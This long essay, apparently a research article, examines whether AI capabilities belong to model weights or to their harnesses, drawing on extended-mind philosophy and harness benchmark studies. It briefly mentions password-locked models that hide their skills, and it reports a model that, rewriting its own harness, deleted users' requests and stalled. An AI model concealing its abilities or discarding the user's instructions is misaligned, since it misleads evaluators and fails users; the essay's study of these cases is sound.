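Philosophers were debating a similar boundary, between a person's mind and the things around it, long before language models used tools. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape mentally takes about a second. Pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. If a chip in the brain turned the shape, we would call that part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers ask why using the button should be different.

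Clark and Chalmers claim that if part of the world does a job that we would call thinking if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the thinking. Other philosophers call this the parity principle. Clark and Chalmers apply it to memory with the story of Inga and Otto, who both want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address there. In their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address.

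They don't think this is true of every book a person opens. Otto's notebook counts because he rarely acts without it, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. It may also matter that he accepted each fact when he wrote it down. A guidebook he consulted once would be much less likely to qualify.

The same conditions can be used to sort the parts of a scaffold fairly well. A file of notes that a programming assistant loads at the start of every session resembles Otto's notebook, while a web page it opens only once is more like the guidebook. By the parity principle, if a model with a user's diet trained into its weights would count as remembering it, then a system that always loads a note about the diet remembers it too.

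Clark and Chalmers consider an objection very close to the weights view, that the real mind is the package of abilities we can take anywhere, and that notebooks and calculators are extras because we can lose them. They agree that this package is interesting in its own right, but they think what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when we need it. An engineer who always wore a slide rule on his belt would have it available as reliably as many of his own abilities. They add that brains may develop in ways that rely on the tools around them. Similarly, OpenAI's models learn in a setup that keeps their reasoning.

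But the objection is stronger for a model than for Otto. There is only one Otto, with one notebook, whereas a company can run identical weights in thousands of different harnesses at once. When so many systems share one component, it is natural to ask what that component can do in all of them.

Clark and Chalmers also cite Edwin Hutchins, whose *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) treats navigating a ship as a task that a crew carries out with its instruments. One sailor might read a landmark's direction from a compass, another write it down, and a third draw it on the chart. It might be best to say that the crew, rather than any one sailor, can work out the ship's position. We can say this without deciding whether the chart is part of anybody's mind. Similarly, several copies of a model share the work in a chat app's "deep research" feature.

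### The pencil objection

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to conclude that a thing is part of the thinking because it interacts with a thinker. They open with a joke in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that "it was coupled to the mathematician". They complain that he looks only at how a thing is connected to a thinker and ignores what happens inside the thing. Clark (2006) replied, and Lassiter and Kagan (2013), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, also argue that the charge fails.

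Applied to AI, the objection is that a harness doesn't become part of a model just because the two exchange text. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who says that the harness is part of the model. But the system view claims only that the model and harness have capabilities together. Similarly, whether a mathematician with a pencil can multiply two ten-digit numbers depends only on whether the two reliably get the right answer, and most people would need the pencil. It doesn't depend on whether the pencil thinks, which is a question about what goes on inside the pencil.

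The modest claim is easier to defend but less informative. A person who can phone a tax lawyer friend can reliably answer hard tax questions, but we learn almost nothing from this about the person. The system view is right that the combination succeeds, but it must also explain what each part contributed.

### Too many systems

A more practical complaint is that the system view attributes capabilities to too many separate things. If a system is the weights plus a particular scaffold, then changing the prompt or the temperature setting makes a new system. Ten prompts, three temperatures and four harnesses make 120 systems. If a company tests its product and then changes one line of the hidden prompt, the test results technically describe a system that no longer exists. Philosophers have a similar worry about extended minds. Kirchhoff's *Extended cognition and constitution* refers to the threat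 of "cognitive bloat", in which arguments like the one about Otto count too much of the world as part of the mind.

The models with hidden skills make the difficulty worse. If each prompt makes a separate system, then a model with its password and the same model without it are two systems, and only one can program well. That is consistent, but it suggests that typing a meaningless string creates the ability to program, which is very hard to believe.

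The best reply is that we needn't distinguish systems so finely. A ship's crew is still the same crew when one sailor goes off duty, because we identify a crew by its ship and its work. We can likewise group AI systems by their purpose and by what companies put into use. Harding and Sharadin suggest how to do this in their discussion of deployment-specific abilities. The tester works out which conditions will stay the same in use and which will vary, then tests across the ones that vary.

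Users of a website chatbot can change only the prompt, so one system covers everything they might type, including any password they might discover. Some customer-service bots cover much less because people can choose only from a fixed menu of questions. A small edit to the hidden prompt leaves the system the same for most purposes, but a tester might reasonably repeat the tests after a large edit.

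Testing the whole system works well when one company controls the scaffold. It works much less well for weights that anyone can download, because nobody can list in advance all the systems people will build with them. To assess such weights usefully, a tester has to decide which scaffolds to include and how much of the task the scaffold may do.

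## How much help a scaffold may give

Suppose a tester allows any scaffold that someone could write. One such scaffold is a prompt that lists the answers to the test, and any model that can copy text will score 100% with it. So if we say a model can do whatever it reliably does under at least one set of conditions, then nearly every model can pass nearly every exam.

The system view has the same problem. A model and an answer sheet together pass the exam, and if a capability requires nothing more, anyone can create one by pasting in the answers. That capability disappears as soon as the examiners change the questions. Both views need some limit on how much of a task the scaffold may do.

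### One set of weights for every function

Banning answer sheets isn't enough, because a prompt can also contain a complete method. Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute anything a computer can compute if given the right prompt. This property is called Turing completeness.

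The same weights have to serve for every function. For any function $\varphi$ that a computer can calculate, somebody can write a prompt $\pi_\varphi$, and that one prompt works for every input $x$, however long. With $\Gamma$ for the transformer:

$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x)$$

Here "tokenize" turns the input into tokens, "generate" runs the transformer repeatedly until it produces a stop token, and "readout" extracts the answer from the output.

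The prompt in this proof is a program for an imaginary machine with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s. Each instruction tells the machine to move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current digit is a 0 (or a 1), or halt. The transformer carries out the program one instruction at a time and writes down each step as one or more tokens. From this record it works out where it is in the program and what is on the tapes. When it reaches the halt instruction, it writes out the answer. The scheme needs only 23 different tokens.

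Qiu and colleagues rule out some ways the result might be trivial. The weights can't have memorised every function, because there are infinitely many functions and the transformer is finite. The prompt can't list the answers, because it is also finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. The translation steps can't be doing the calculation either, because they take time proportional to the length of the text and many functions take much longer to compute.

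By the simple definition, this transformer can balance accounts, check proofs and play perfect chess, though very slowly. Harding and Sharadin's requirement that the model be trying doesn't help much, because a transformer running a program for addition passes their behavioural test. It seems more sensible to say that the transformer can follow programs and that whoever wrote the prompt knows how to add. Similarly, we don't call a laptop's processor good at chess just because it can run a chess program.

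The proof doesn't show that any trained model is Turing complete. Qiu and colleagues designed the transformer by hand, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified way of passing information between tokens, and a record that can grow as long as the job requires. Training might never produce such weights. A trained model also makes mistakes. If it carried out each step correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get through a program of 1,000 steps without error only about 37% of the time:

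$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Short programs raise a different problem. A prompt that spells out long division may enable a model that follows instructions well to divide. We then have to decide whether the prompt's author revealed an ability or supplied one.

### What the scaffold adds

Scaffolds can help in several ways, some of which replace more of the weights' work than others. One is to supply information, such as a fact from a web page, a worked example or a hint. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes a way to measure the effect on tasks with steps that depend on earlier results. Testers run each task with nothing supplied, with the correct earlier results, and with false ones, which show how easily a bad hint misleads the model. Suppose the task is to read two figures off a chart and work out the percentage change. If a model succeeds 40% of the time on its own and 90% when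 the prompt gives the two figures, it can calculate but often misreads charts.

A scaffold can also supply extra computation by running the weights more times to reason, retry or draw several answers. This adds no facts, but it can make a large difference. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier result that transformers can't work out whether a list contains an odd number of 1s unless they can write out intermediate steps.

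Memory keeps the model's output for later runs to use. The written record in the Turing completeness proof does this, and so does a harness that saves notes to a file. However, notes from an earlier attempt at the same test could give the model answers.

Finally, the scaffold can get something else to do the work, such as a calculator, a specialised solver or a stronger model. The result then comes from outside the weights. A second copy of the same model is a mixed case, since it adds only more computation by the same weights and can't easily supply a skill they lack. *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one copy of a model proposes each step and another reviews it before it takes effect. Compared with an optimised harness made of ordinary code, this scored 4 percentage points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but 12 points lower with the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen reviewer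 replaced 66% of the steps it checked, and its changes did more harm than good.

A scaffold that supplies information or outside work can do part of the task in place of the weights, while extra computation and memory mostly give the weights more chances to do it.

### Counting the answers in a prompt

For information, there is a simple upper limit on how much a prompt can give away. One bit is the answer to one yes/no question. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. An instruction of six tokens, such as "Let's think step by step", therefore carries at most

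$$6 \times 15.6 \approx 94 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and this instruction raises a model's score from 20% to 60%, a gain of 400 correct answers. Each answer takes about 10 bits to write down. Even if the instruction's author had known every answer and used its six tokens to encode them, 94 bits could hold only about nine. The other 390 or so new correct answers must have come from the weights, or from the extra computation that the instruction set off.

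A prompt that lists the answers to a test of 100 yes/no questions carries 100 bits, almost the same amount as the six-token instruction, but those bits are the entire answer key. A score of 100% with this prompt proves only that the model can copy. We should therefore compare the information in a prompt with the size of the answer key.

The same arithmetic applies to a tester who tries many prompts and reports the best result. Choosing one prompt out of 1,000 can pass on at most about 10 bits of information about the test. That is very little, but it can still raise a score. If a model guessed at random on 1,000 yes/no questions, the best of 1,000 prompts would score about 55% by luck.

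Counting the bits of information in a scaffold detects only leaked answers. "Add the two numbers" and "ask the calculator" are equally short instructions, and either can produce correct answers to any number of sums, but only the first relies on the weights to add.

### Where to draw the line

Harding and Sharadin anticipate cases like the answer sheet and call such conditions "gerrymandered". Their test of whether a model is trying excludes them, because a model copying from the list gives the same answers even when the tester changes the questions.

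A harness that solves the problem itself also passes this test. If the harness sends "23 + 34" to a calculator and the model copies out the result, the output responds to every change just as it would if the model were adding, and only inspecting the harness would show where the addition takes place. Harding and Sharadin are also permissive about methods in general. They write that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would seem fair to say that he could detect forgeries. This is reasonable for Kevin because his memory is part of him, but the argument is weaker when the method is in a file outside the model.

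Another limit is a cap on the scaffold's length or on the compute used to run it. A length cap rules out long answer sheets, but it has to count the code of any tool the prompt can call, or else a two-word prompt could call a program of any size. A compute cap also limits what the Turing completeness result allows in practice, because the transformer in the proof writes at least one token per step, so a job of a billion steps needs at least a billion tokens. But a compute cap restricts endless retries much more than it restricts solvers, which often use less compute than the model and, in the case of a calculator, almost none.

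Testers can also require a scaffold to work on questions its author hasn't seen. This rules out an answer sheet but not a calculator, which can do sums its author never saw. If a programmer writes rules that cover every case of a certain type, the program's success on that type reflects the programmer's intelligence, and the program shows its own only when it handles something the programmer didn't prepare for. So the unseen questions need to differ in kind from the ones the author prepared for, not just in their details.

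This argument about developers can be taken too far, since developers also choose the training data and method, and someone has put in nearly everything a finished model can do. The difference between writing a rule and training a model is one of degree. A rule for one type of question helps with little else, whereas training on enormous amounts of text lets the weights handle many tasks that nobody listed in advance.

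A related check is to move the scaffold to another model. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex raised the scores of six other models, without further adjustment, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line. The gains averaged about 10 percentage points and ranged from 4 for GPT-4.1 to 23 for GLM-5. The harness evidently contains help that isn't specific to one set of weights. But models also differ in how well they use the same help. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), a harness developed with a weaker Qwen model raised that model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini followed the harness's recipe for calculations in 94.2% of its attempts, and Qwen in only 30.8%. Transfer can also be incomplete. In *ExpHarness* (2026), harnesses moved from large models to small ones fell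 short of harnesses trained for the small models.

The strictest limit allows only scaffolds that the model writes itself. Whatever such a scaffold contributes comes from the model's weights or from the tools and examples the model had while writing it. This limit is a good test of what a model could do on its own, but a poor test of what people could do with it, because they can give it scaffolds that it couldn't write.

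### The same problem inside a network

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks met this difficulty some years earlier. To test whether a network's internal signals record some property of a sentence, such as which words are nouns, they train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict the property from the signals. If the probe succeeds, the information might be in the signals, or the probe might have learned the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task, provided the signals preserve the original input.

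They proposed giving the probe a second task that the network couldn't have prepared for. Each word gets a part of speech at random and keeps it throughout, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real score and the score on the random labels the probe's selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model:

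| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (linear) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| More flexible (one hidden layer) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes do equally well on the real task. But the flexible one does almost as well on the nonsense task as on the real one, so its success is much weaker evidence about what ELMo had recorded.

Anyone testing a harness can apply the same idea by replacing only the weights with ones that are poor at the task and measuring how far the score falls. If it hardly falls, the score came mainly from the harness.

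A control has to match the shortcut that the tester suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by recognising how far into a model's reasoning each signal occurred. One control therefore shuffled labels only among signals from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. Controls can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt as the probe and got 74.48% on random labels, which made the probe look unselective although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, because the network's signals help the probe identify the word. Likewise, when a weak model replaces the original in a harness, some of the remaining score might come from the weak model rather than the harness.

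### The relative view

None of these limits is right for every purpose, and the relative view makes the choice of limit part of the claim. Let $w$ be the weights, $X$ the task, $S$ the class of scaffolds allowed, and $b$ the budget. Then the capability of the weights is the best rate of success that any allowed scaffold achieves within the budget:

$$C(w, X \mid S, b) = \max_{\substack{s \in S \\ \text{cost}(s) \le b}} P(\text{success at } X \mid w, s)$$

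Someone who wants a yes or no answer can add a threshold, such as 90%, above which success counts as reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model performs as follows on a set of programming tasks:

| Scaffold | Cost per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, immediate answer | $0.01 | 20% |
| Plain prompt, room to reason | $0.10 | 45% |
| Harness with tools | $1 | 60% |
| Harness with tools and 20 attempts | $20 | 75% |

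If the class of allowed scaffolds contains only prompts and the budget is $1, the model's capability is 45%. With tools allowed it is 60%, and with $20 to spend it is 75%. All three figures describe the same weights. Allowing more scaffolds or more money cannot lower the figure.

The system view and the weights view are the two extremes of the formula. In the system view, $S$ contains a single scaffold, so $C$ is the success rate of that system. In the weights view, $S$ contains every possible scaffold and $b$ has no limit, so the capability depends only on the weights and the task. But $S$ then includes the answer sheet, so $C$ is close to 100% for any model that can copy. To say anything useful, someone who holds the weights view has to choose a narrower $S$, as Harding and Sharadin do with their requirement of trying.

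The formula takes the best scaffold, whereas *The Master Key Hypothesis* averages over a range of prompts. If one prompt out of ten leads to 90% success and the other nine lead to 10%, the best result is 90% and the average is 18%. The average is a better guide to what a casual user will get, and the best result to what a determined attacker will find.

Writing a scaffold and running it are separate costs in the budget. A company may spend a great deal on a harness once and then run it cheaply a million times, or spend little on building it and a great deal on running it. The reviewing arrangement in *Harness-Zero* needed at least two model calls per step and took about 237 seconds per attempt, against 100 for a simple harness. Counting only running costs can make an expensively built harness look almost free.

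A capability can depend on what a tester allows and still be a matter of fact. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, but its boiling point is fixed once we state the pressure. The conditions are harder to state for AI. Pressure is one number, but two testers could disagree about what "any harness that a skilled engineer could write in a week" includes. Standard conditions would help, and ARC Prize's minimal harness is one attempt to set them.

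### When a stronger model writes the harness

The limits are hardest to apply when a capable AI model writes the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one model, the builder, write a scaffold for a weaker model, the target, whose weights stayed frozen. They used four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Some questions ask whether a character knows that an object has moved, and others ask what one character thinks another believes.

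Each builder worked inside a coding assistant. It received instructions, an example of how to call the target, and a sample of 195 questions with their answers. It could write anything, including prompts, fixed rules and complete solvers, and test the result on the sample, which it usually did about five times. A person then ran the finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions with no further help from the builder. The full set appears to include the sample, but 195 questions are too few to explain the gains. There were 72 of these runs, 57 of them with GPT-5.4-mini as the target.

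With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 out of 1 across the four benchmarks. Every harness raised its score, to 0.763 on average. The best harness, written by GPT-5.5, raised it to 0.912, fixing 1,717 wrong answers and spoiling 105 right ones. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 with a plain prompt.

The results fit the relative view well. This is the best score for GPT-5.4-mini as the class of permitted scaffolds widens:

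| Scaffolds allowed | Best score |
|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 0.488 |
| Harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini wrote itself | 0.762 |
| Harnesses that any of the models wrote | 0.912 |
| Harnesses by models or people | 0.939 |
| Anything, including a list of answers | 1.000 (by definition) |

But the score alone doesn't show whether the model or the harness answered the questions. For 18 of the runs, Qian and colleagues report what share of the answers came from code or fixed rules. In one run, by Claude Opus 4.7, the share was 100%, and the harness scored 0.879. GPT-5.4-mini's weights could have been deleted without changing that score, so they deserve no credit for the gain. On the system view, the combination still answers the questions, but only because the harness answers them by itself.

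A cap on length wouldn't have caught this, because that harness had 1,052 lines of code, while another with 1,553 lines left 90% of the questions to the model. Testing on unseen questions didn't catch it either, because the rules work on new questions of the same type. On BigToM, the benchmark where code answered the largest share, the wording often reveals whether a character saw the change, and that is usually enough to work out the answer.

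Across these runs, harnesses that answered more questions by code tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. The best harness answered 86% of the questions that way. Qian and colleagues nevertheless describe scaffolding partly as recovering "latent competence" that the target already has. Their main evidence is that the gain was larger on benchmarks where the target started lower (a correlation of 0.75). But a solver that ignored the target would produce the same pattern. If it scored 0.9 with any model, it would add 0.4 to a model that started at 0.5 and only 0.1 to one that started at 0.8.

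Some of the gain probably does belong to GPT-5.4-mini. With the plain prompt it scored 0.412 on a benchmark of two-choice questions, which is worse than chance. That suggests it was misreading questions or giving answers in the wrong form, and fixing such problems reveals skill, just as turning the lights on for Kevin does. Code also did less on MuMA-ToM, which involves free-form conversation. It answered about 36% of the questions there on average, leaving the rest to the model.

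GPT-5.4-mini also deserves some credit for the harnesses it wrote for itself. They raised its score by about 0.22 on average when it worked in the coding assistant Cursor and by 0.17 in Codex. It had the same 195 answered questions as the other builders, and its harnesses also relied on code, in one case for 75% of the answers. But a model that writes a program to do a job has shown that it can get the job done, just as a person would have.

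The rest of the gain is better evidence about the builders. When Opus 4.7 wrote the harness, the target's average score rose from 0.711 at Opus's lowest reasoning setting to 0.856 at its highest. The target was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the builder. Qian and colleagues similarly count spotting patterns in the questions as part of the builder's capability, and they suggest using the target's final score as a benchmark for builders.

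The harnesses were tested only on the four kinds of question that the builders had seen. On a new kind of question, the rules would probably have failed, while GPT-5.4-mini would still have given some answer. A fifth benchmark, kept secret from the builders, would help separate what the builders put into the harness from what the target could do with it.

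## Experiments that separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's

In most of their runs, Qian and colleagues put one frozen model into many different harnesses. This shows how much harnesses differ, but not how much the weights matter, because the weights hardly varied. In a crossed design, researchers run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks and compare every combination.

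The smallest version has two models and two harnesses. Suppose, with invented figures, that they score as follows:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 50 |
| Strong model | 60 | 65 |

Replacing the weak model in the plain harness with the strong model in the rich one raises the score from 20 to 65, a gain of 45 points. If an engineer changes the harness first, it adds 30 points and the model then adds 15. If she changes the model first, it adds 40 points and the harness then adds only 5. The harness's share of the gain is therefore two-thirds or one-ninth, depending on which she changes first.

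The engineer could average each part's gains over the two orders, which gives the harness 17.5 points and the model 27.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide what a team earns together. The shares add up to 45, but no single step produces a gain of 17.5. The average is one rule for splitting credit, and she could reasonably choose another.

The two orders disagree because the rich harness helps the weak model much more than the strong one. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here it is the harness's gain with the strong model minus its gain with the weak one:

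$$(65-60)-(50-20)=-25$$

If the interaction were zero, both orders would give the same split. When it isn't, no single division of the credit exists.

The strong model in the table still wins in both harnesses, so we can call it the better model without naming a harness, although we can't say whether it is better by 40 points or by 15. This stable ranking favours the weights view, whereas a ranking that changed with the harness would favour the system view.

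### Princeton's leaderboard

Much of the public data comes from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the first 21,730 attempts at tasks, by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The total has since reached 26,597, and the team has paused adding models to work on measuring reliability.

The 2025 study only partly crossed models with scaffolds, because it used a single scaffold for most benchmarks. On two others, Kapoor and colleagues compared a scaffold built for the benchmark with a "generalist" one that has the same setup for every task. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and answer questions about the results. It did better in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a sample of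 50 programming tasks. On a web-browsing benchmark, they compared two specialised scaffolds. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

They also discovered that the prompt of a specialised scaffold for a customer-service benchmark contained some of the benchmark's own examples, so they threw out the scaffold's results. They found this only by reading logs after paying for the runs.

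Three models on SWE-bench Verified Mini show how a ranking can hold while the gaps change. These are the scores on Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page:

| Model | SWE-Agent (specialised) | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 72% | 40% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 2% |

The order is the same in both harnesses, but o4-mini leads Gemini by 30 points in SWE-Agent and by only 4 in the generalist harness. A model that can fix half of these bugs in one harness and almost none in another probably had trouble operating the second harness. Such trouble is a failure of performance in Harding and Sharadin's sense, like Kevin's mistakes in the dark.

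*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 pairs of results, most of them from the Princeton leaderboard, in which the same model ran on the same benchmark in two different harnesses. The median difference was 15.6 points. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, Donahue reports a median difference of 31 points, close to the 30 points found across 15 such pairs on the leaderboard itself.

Still, 15.6 points probably overstates what a change of harness usually does. Donahue ignores which harness won, so luck adds to the difference instead of cancelling out. If every task were a coin toss, two equally good harnesses would differ by a median of about 7 points on a benchmark of 45 tasks. Real tasks are more predictable, so luck adds less than that, but it still adds something. For the pairs from SWE-bench's own records, Donahue also compares each model's highest-scoring system with its lowest-scoring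 one, which inflates the difference further.

Donahue reports that Claude Code beat CORE-Agent, the specialised scaffold for CORE-Bench, with every Claude model tested. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages list a fourth model that Donahue leaves out:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
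| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.1 scores highest of the four models in CORE-Agent and lowest in Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so its four-task lead over Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent could easily be luck. Luck is much less likely to explain its 16-task deficit in Claude Code. The other three models rank in the same order in both harnesses.

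### When the benchmark is wrong

These results also depend on the tasks and how testers grade them. When the Princeton team checked Opus 4.5's Claude Code answers by hand, its score rose from 77.8% to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then went through the logs and found errors in 15 of the tasks and shortcuts in 20. They fixed or removed these, added ten new tasks, and ran several models in several harnesses on the 39 tasks of the new version:

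| Harness | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat CORE-Agent by 36 points on the old benchmark but by only 8 on the new one. The reasoning settings varied between runs and many tasks differ, so we can't say how much of the old gap came from faulty tasks. But someone who saw only the old figures would have credited the harness with a far larger effect than the new ones support.

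The new table also contains the clearest change of ranking. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 solved every task and GPT-5.4 only about half. In OpenCode and in the developers' own harnesses, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead. One task is worth 2.6 points, so the small leads mean little, but chance doesn't explain a 49-point gap that vanishes in two other harnesses. The CORE-Agent results alone would not have shown that the two models are about equally good at this work.

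The causes of failure differed between harnesses. CORE-Agent's 26 failures, 19 of them by GPT-5.4, came mostly from wrong calculations or from using the wrong measure. In most of OpenCode's 20, the agent ran out of time on repeated fixes, couldn't install the software it needed, or gave up. On the weights view, CORE-Agent hid GPT-5.4's skill, while on the system view the two together are unreliable. A laboratory about to use CORE-Agent would have learned of the problem only from the second description.

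A harness can also matter a lot without changing the score much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and that only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. On the relative view, a token limit would turn that difference into a difference in capability. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same with both models tested.

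### Which models gain from a better harness

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether strong or weak models benefit more from an improved harness. They used harness evolution, in which a model reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites parts of the harness, repeating this over many tasks while the weights stay frozen. They separately varied the model that solved the tasks and the model that rewrote the harness. They scored each task before using it to revise the harness, so its answer couldn't leak into the harness before scoring.

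These are their results on SWE-bench Verified. The gain is the best one that each model got from three different rewriters, and the last column works out how many of the model's original failures that gain removed:

| Model | Original harness | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 21% |
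| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 10% |

Models of middling strength gained the most. Strong models gained less partly because they had fewer failures left to fix, but they also fixed a smaller share of those failures. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, GPT-OSS-120B gained the most, with 7.0 points. The pattern is less clear on SkillsBench, a set of tasks from many fields, where Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1 points but the weak Qwen3-32B and the strong Opus 4.6 both gained 5.8.

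The weakest models gained little because they couldn't use what the harness offered. In SkillsBench, the harness stores instructions in files called skills, which the model has to load. Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When Qwen3-32B did load a skill, it followed the instructions only 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. Another language model scored how closely each model followed the skill over the course of a task. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus fell from 0.89 to 0.80. In one case, Qwen3-32B treated a list of steps as a finished script and stopped when the script failed, instead of trying the alternatives on the list.

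So the ability to use a scaffold is partly in the weights, and the rankings that Lin and colleagues found favour the view that capability belongs to the weights. Of the three models they used to compare rewriters, the strongest with its worst harness still beat the weakest with its best harness on every benchmark, by 18.6 to 35.2 points. The choice of rewriting model mattered much less than in Qian and colleagues' runs, and the best and worst rewriters differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark.

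But the models in this study scored between 3.6% and 74.2% on the same tasks, while the models whose rankings changed on CORE-Bench were similar in strength.

Other studies disagree about which models gain most from a scaffold. *HarnessX* reports the largest gains for weaker models, up to a "scaffolding ceiling" where the model lacks the reasoning to use what the harness provides. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026), the same written skill helped the strongest models but left weak ones unchanged or worse, even though it already stated the requirements they violated. If gains are small for the weakest and strongest models and large for those in between, a study of only part of that range could find that gains either rise or fall with capability.

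*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) found that the stronger model of each family gained more, but each model had to rewrite its own harness. GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its own score by 9.23 points. Its compaction was deleting information it needed, which made its attempts longer. Luna treated the longer attempts as useless repetition and cut the saved history further. In some tasks it deleted the user's requests and inspected its surroundings until time ran out. Lin and colleagues' rewriters could change only skills, prompts and memories, which may be why even a small model did little damage in their study.

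### A better harness or more attempts

Harness evolution uses a lot of computing because the model attempts the tasks repeatedly, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* by giving simpler methods the same budget. They also point out that earlier studies reported a harness's score on the same tasks they had used for feedback to improve it.

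They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five rounds for each method. In one condition the methods couldn't see whether an answer was right. In the other they could run the benchmark's own tests and keep any answer that passed. These are averages over the three models:

| Method | Without tests | With tests, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt only) |
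| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving the harness never beat simply trying again. Without tests, it was slightly worse than doing nothing, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, the score rose to 79.0%, but most of that gain came from choosing among five answers. A single attempt is a better test of the harness itself, and it scored only 69.7% in the evolved harness, two points more than in the original.

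A difference of two points is also within the noise. GPT-5.4 mini's single-attempt score in the original harness appears twice in the study, as 59.4% and 56.9%, even though each figure is an average of two runs.

On the relative view, much of the gain that seemed to come from a better class of scaffold came from a bigger computing budget. Studies that report a gain from a new harness without matching the computing can't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the budget. Many of the pairs in Donahue's tally have this problem, because the two harnesses often cost very different amounts to run.

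### Commercial harnesses against simple ones

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is best known for measuring their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR usually measures time horizons in two harnesses of its own choosing, and critics have objected. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's time-horizon chart doesn't show this improvement because METR doesn't use them.

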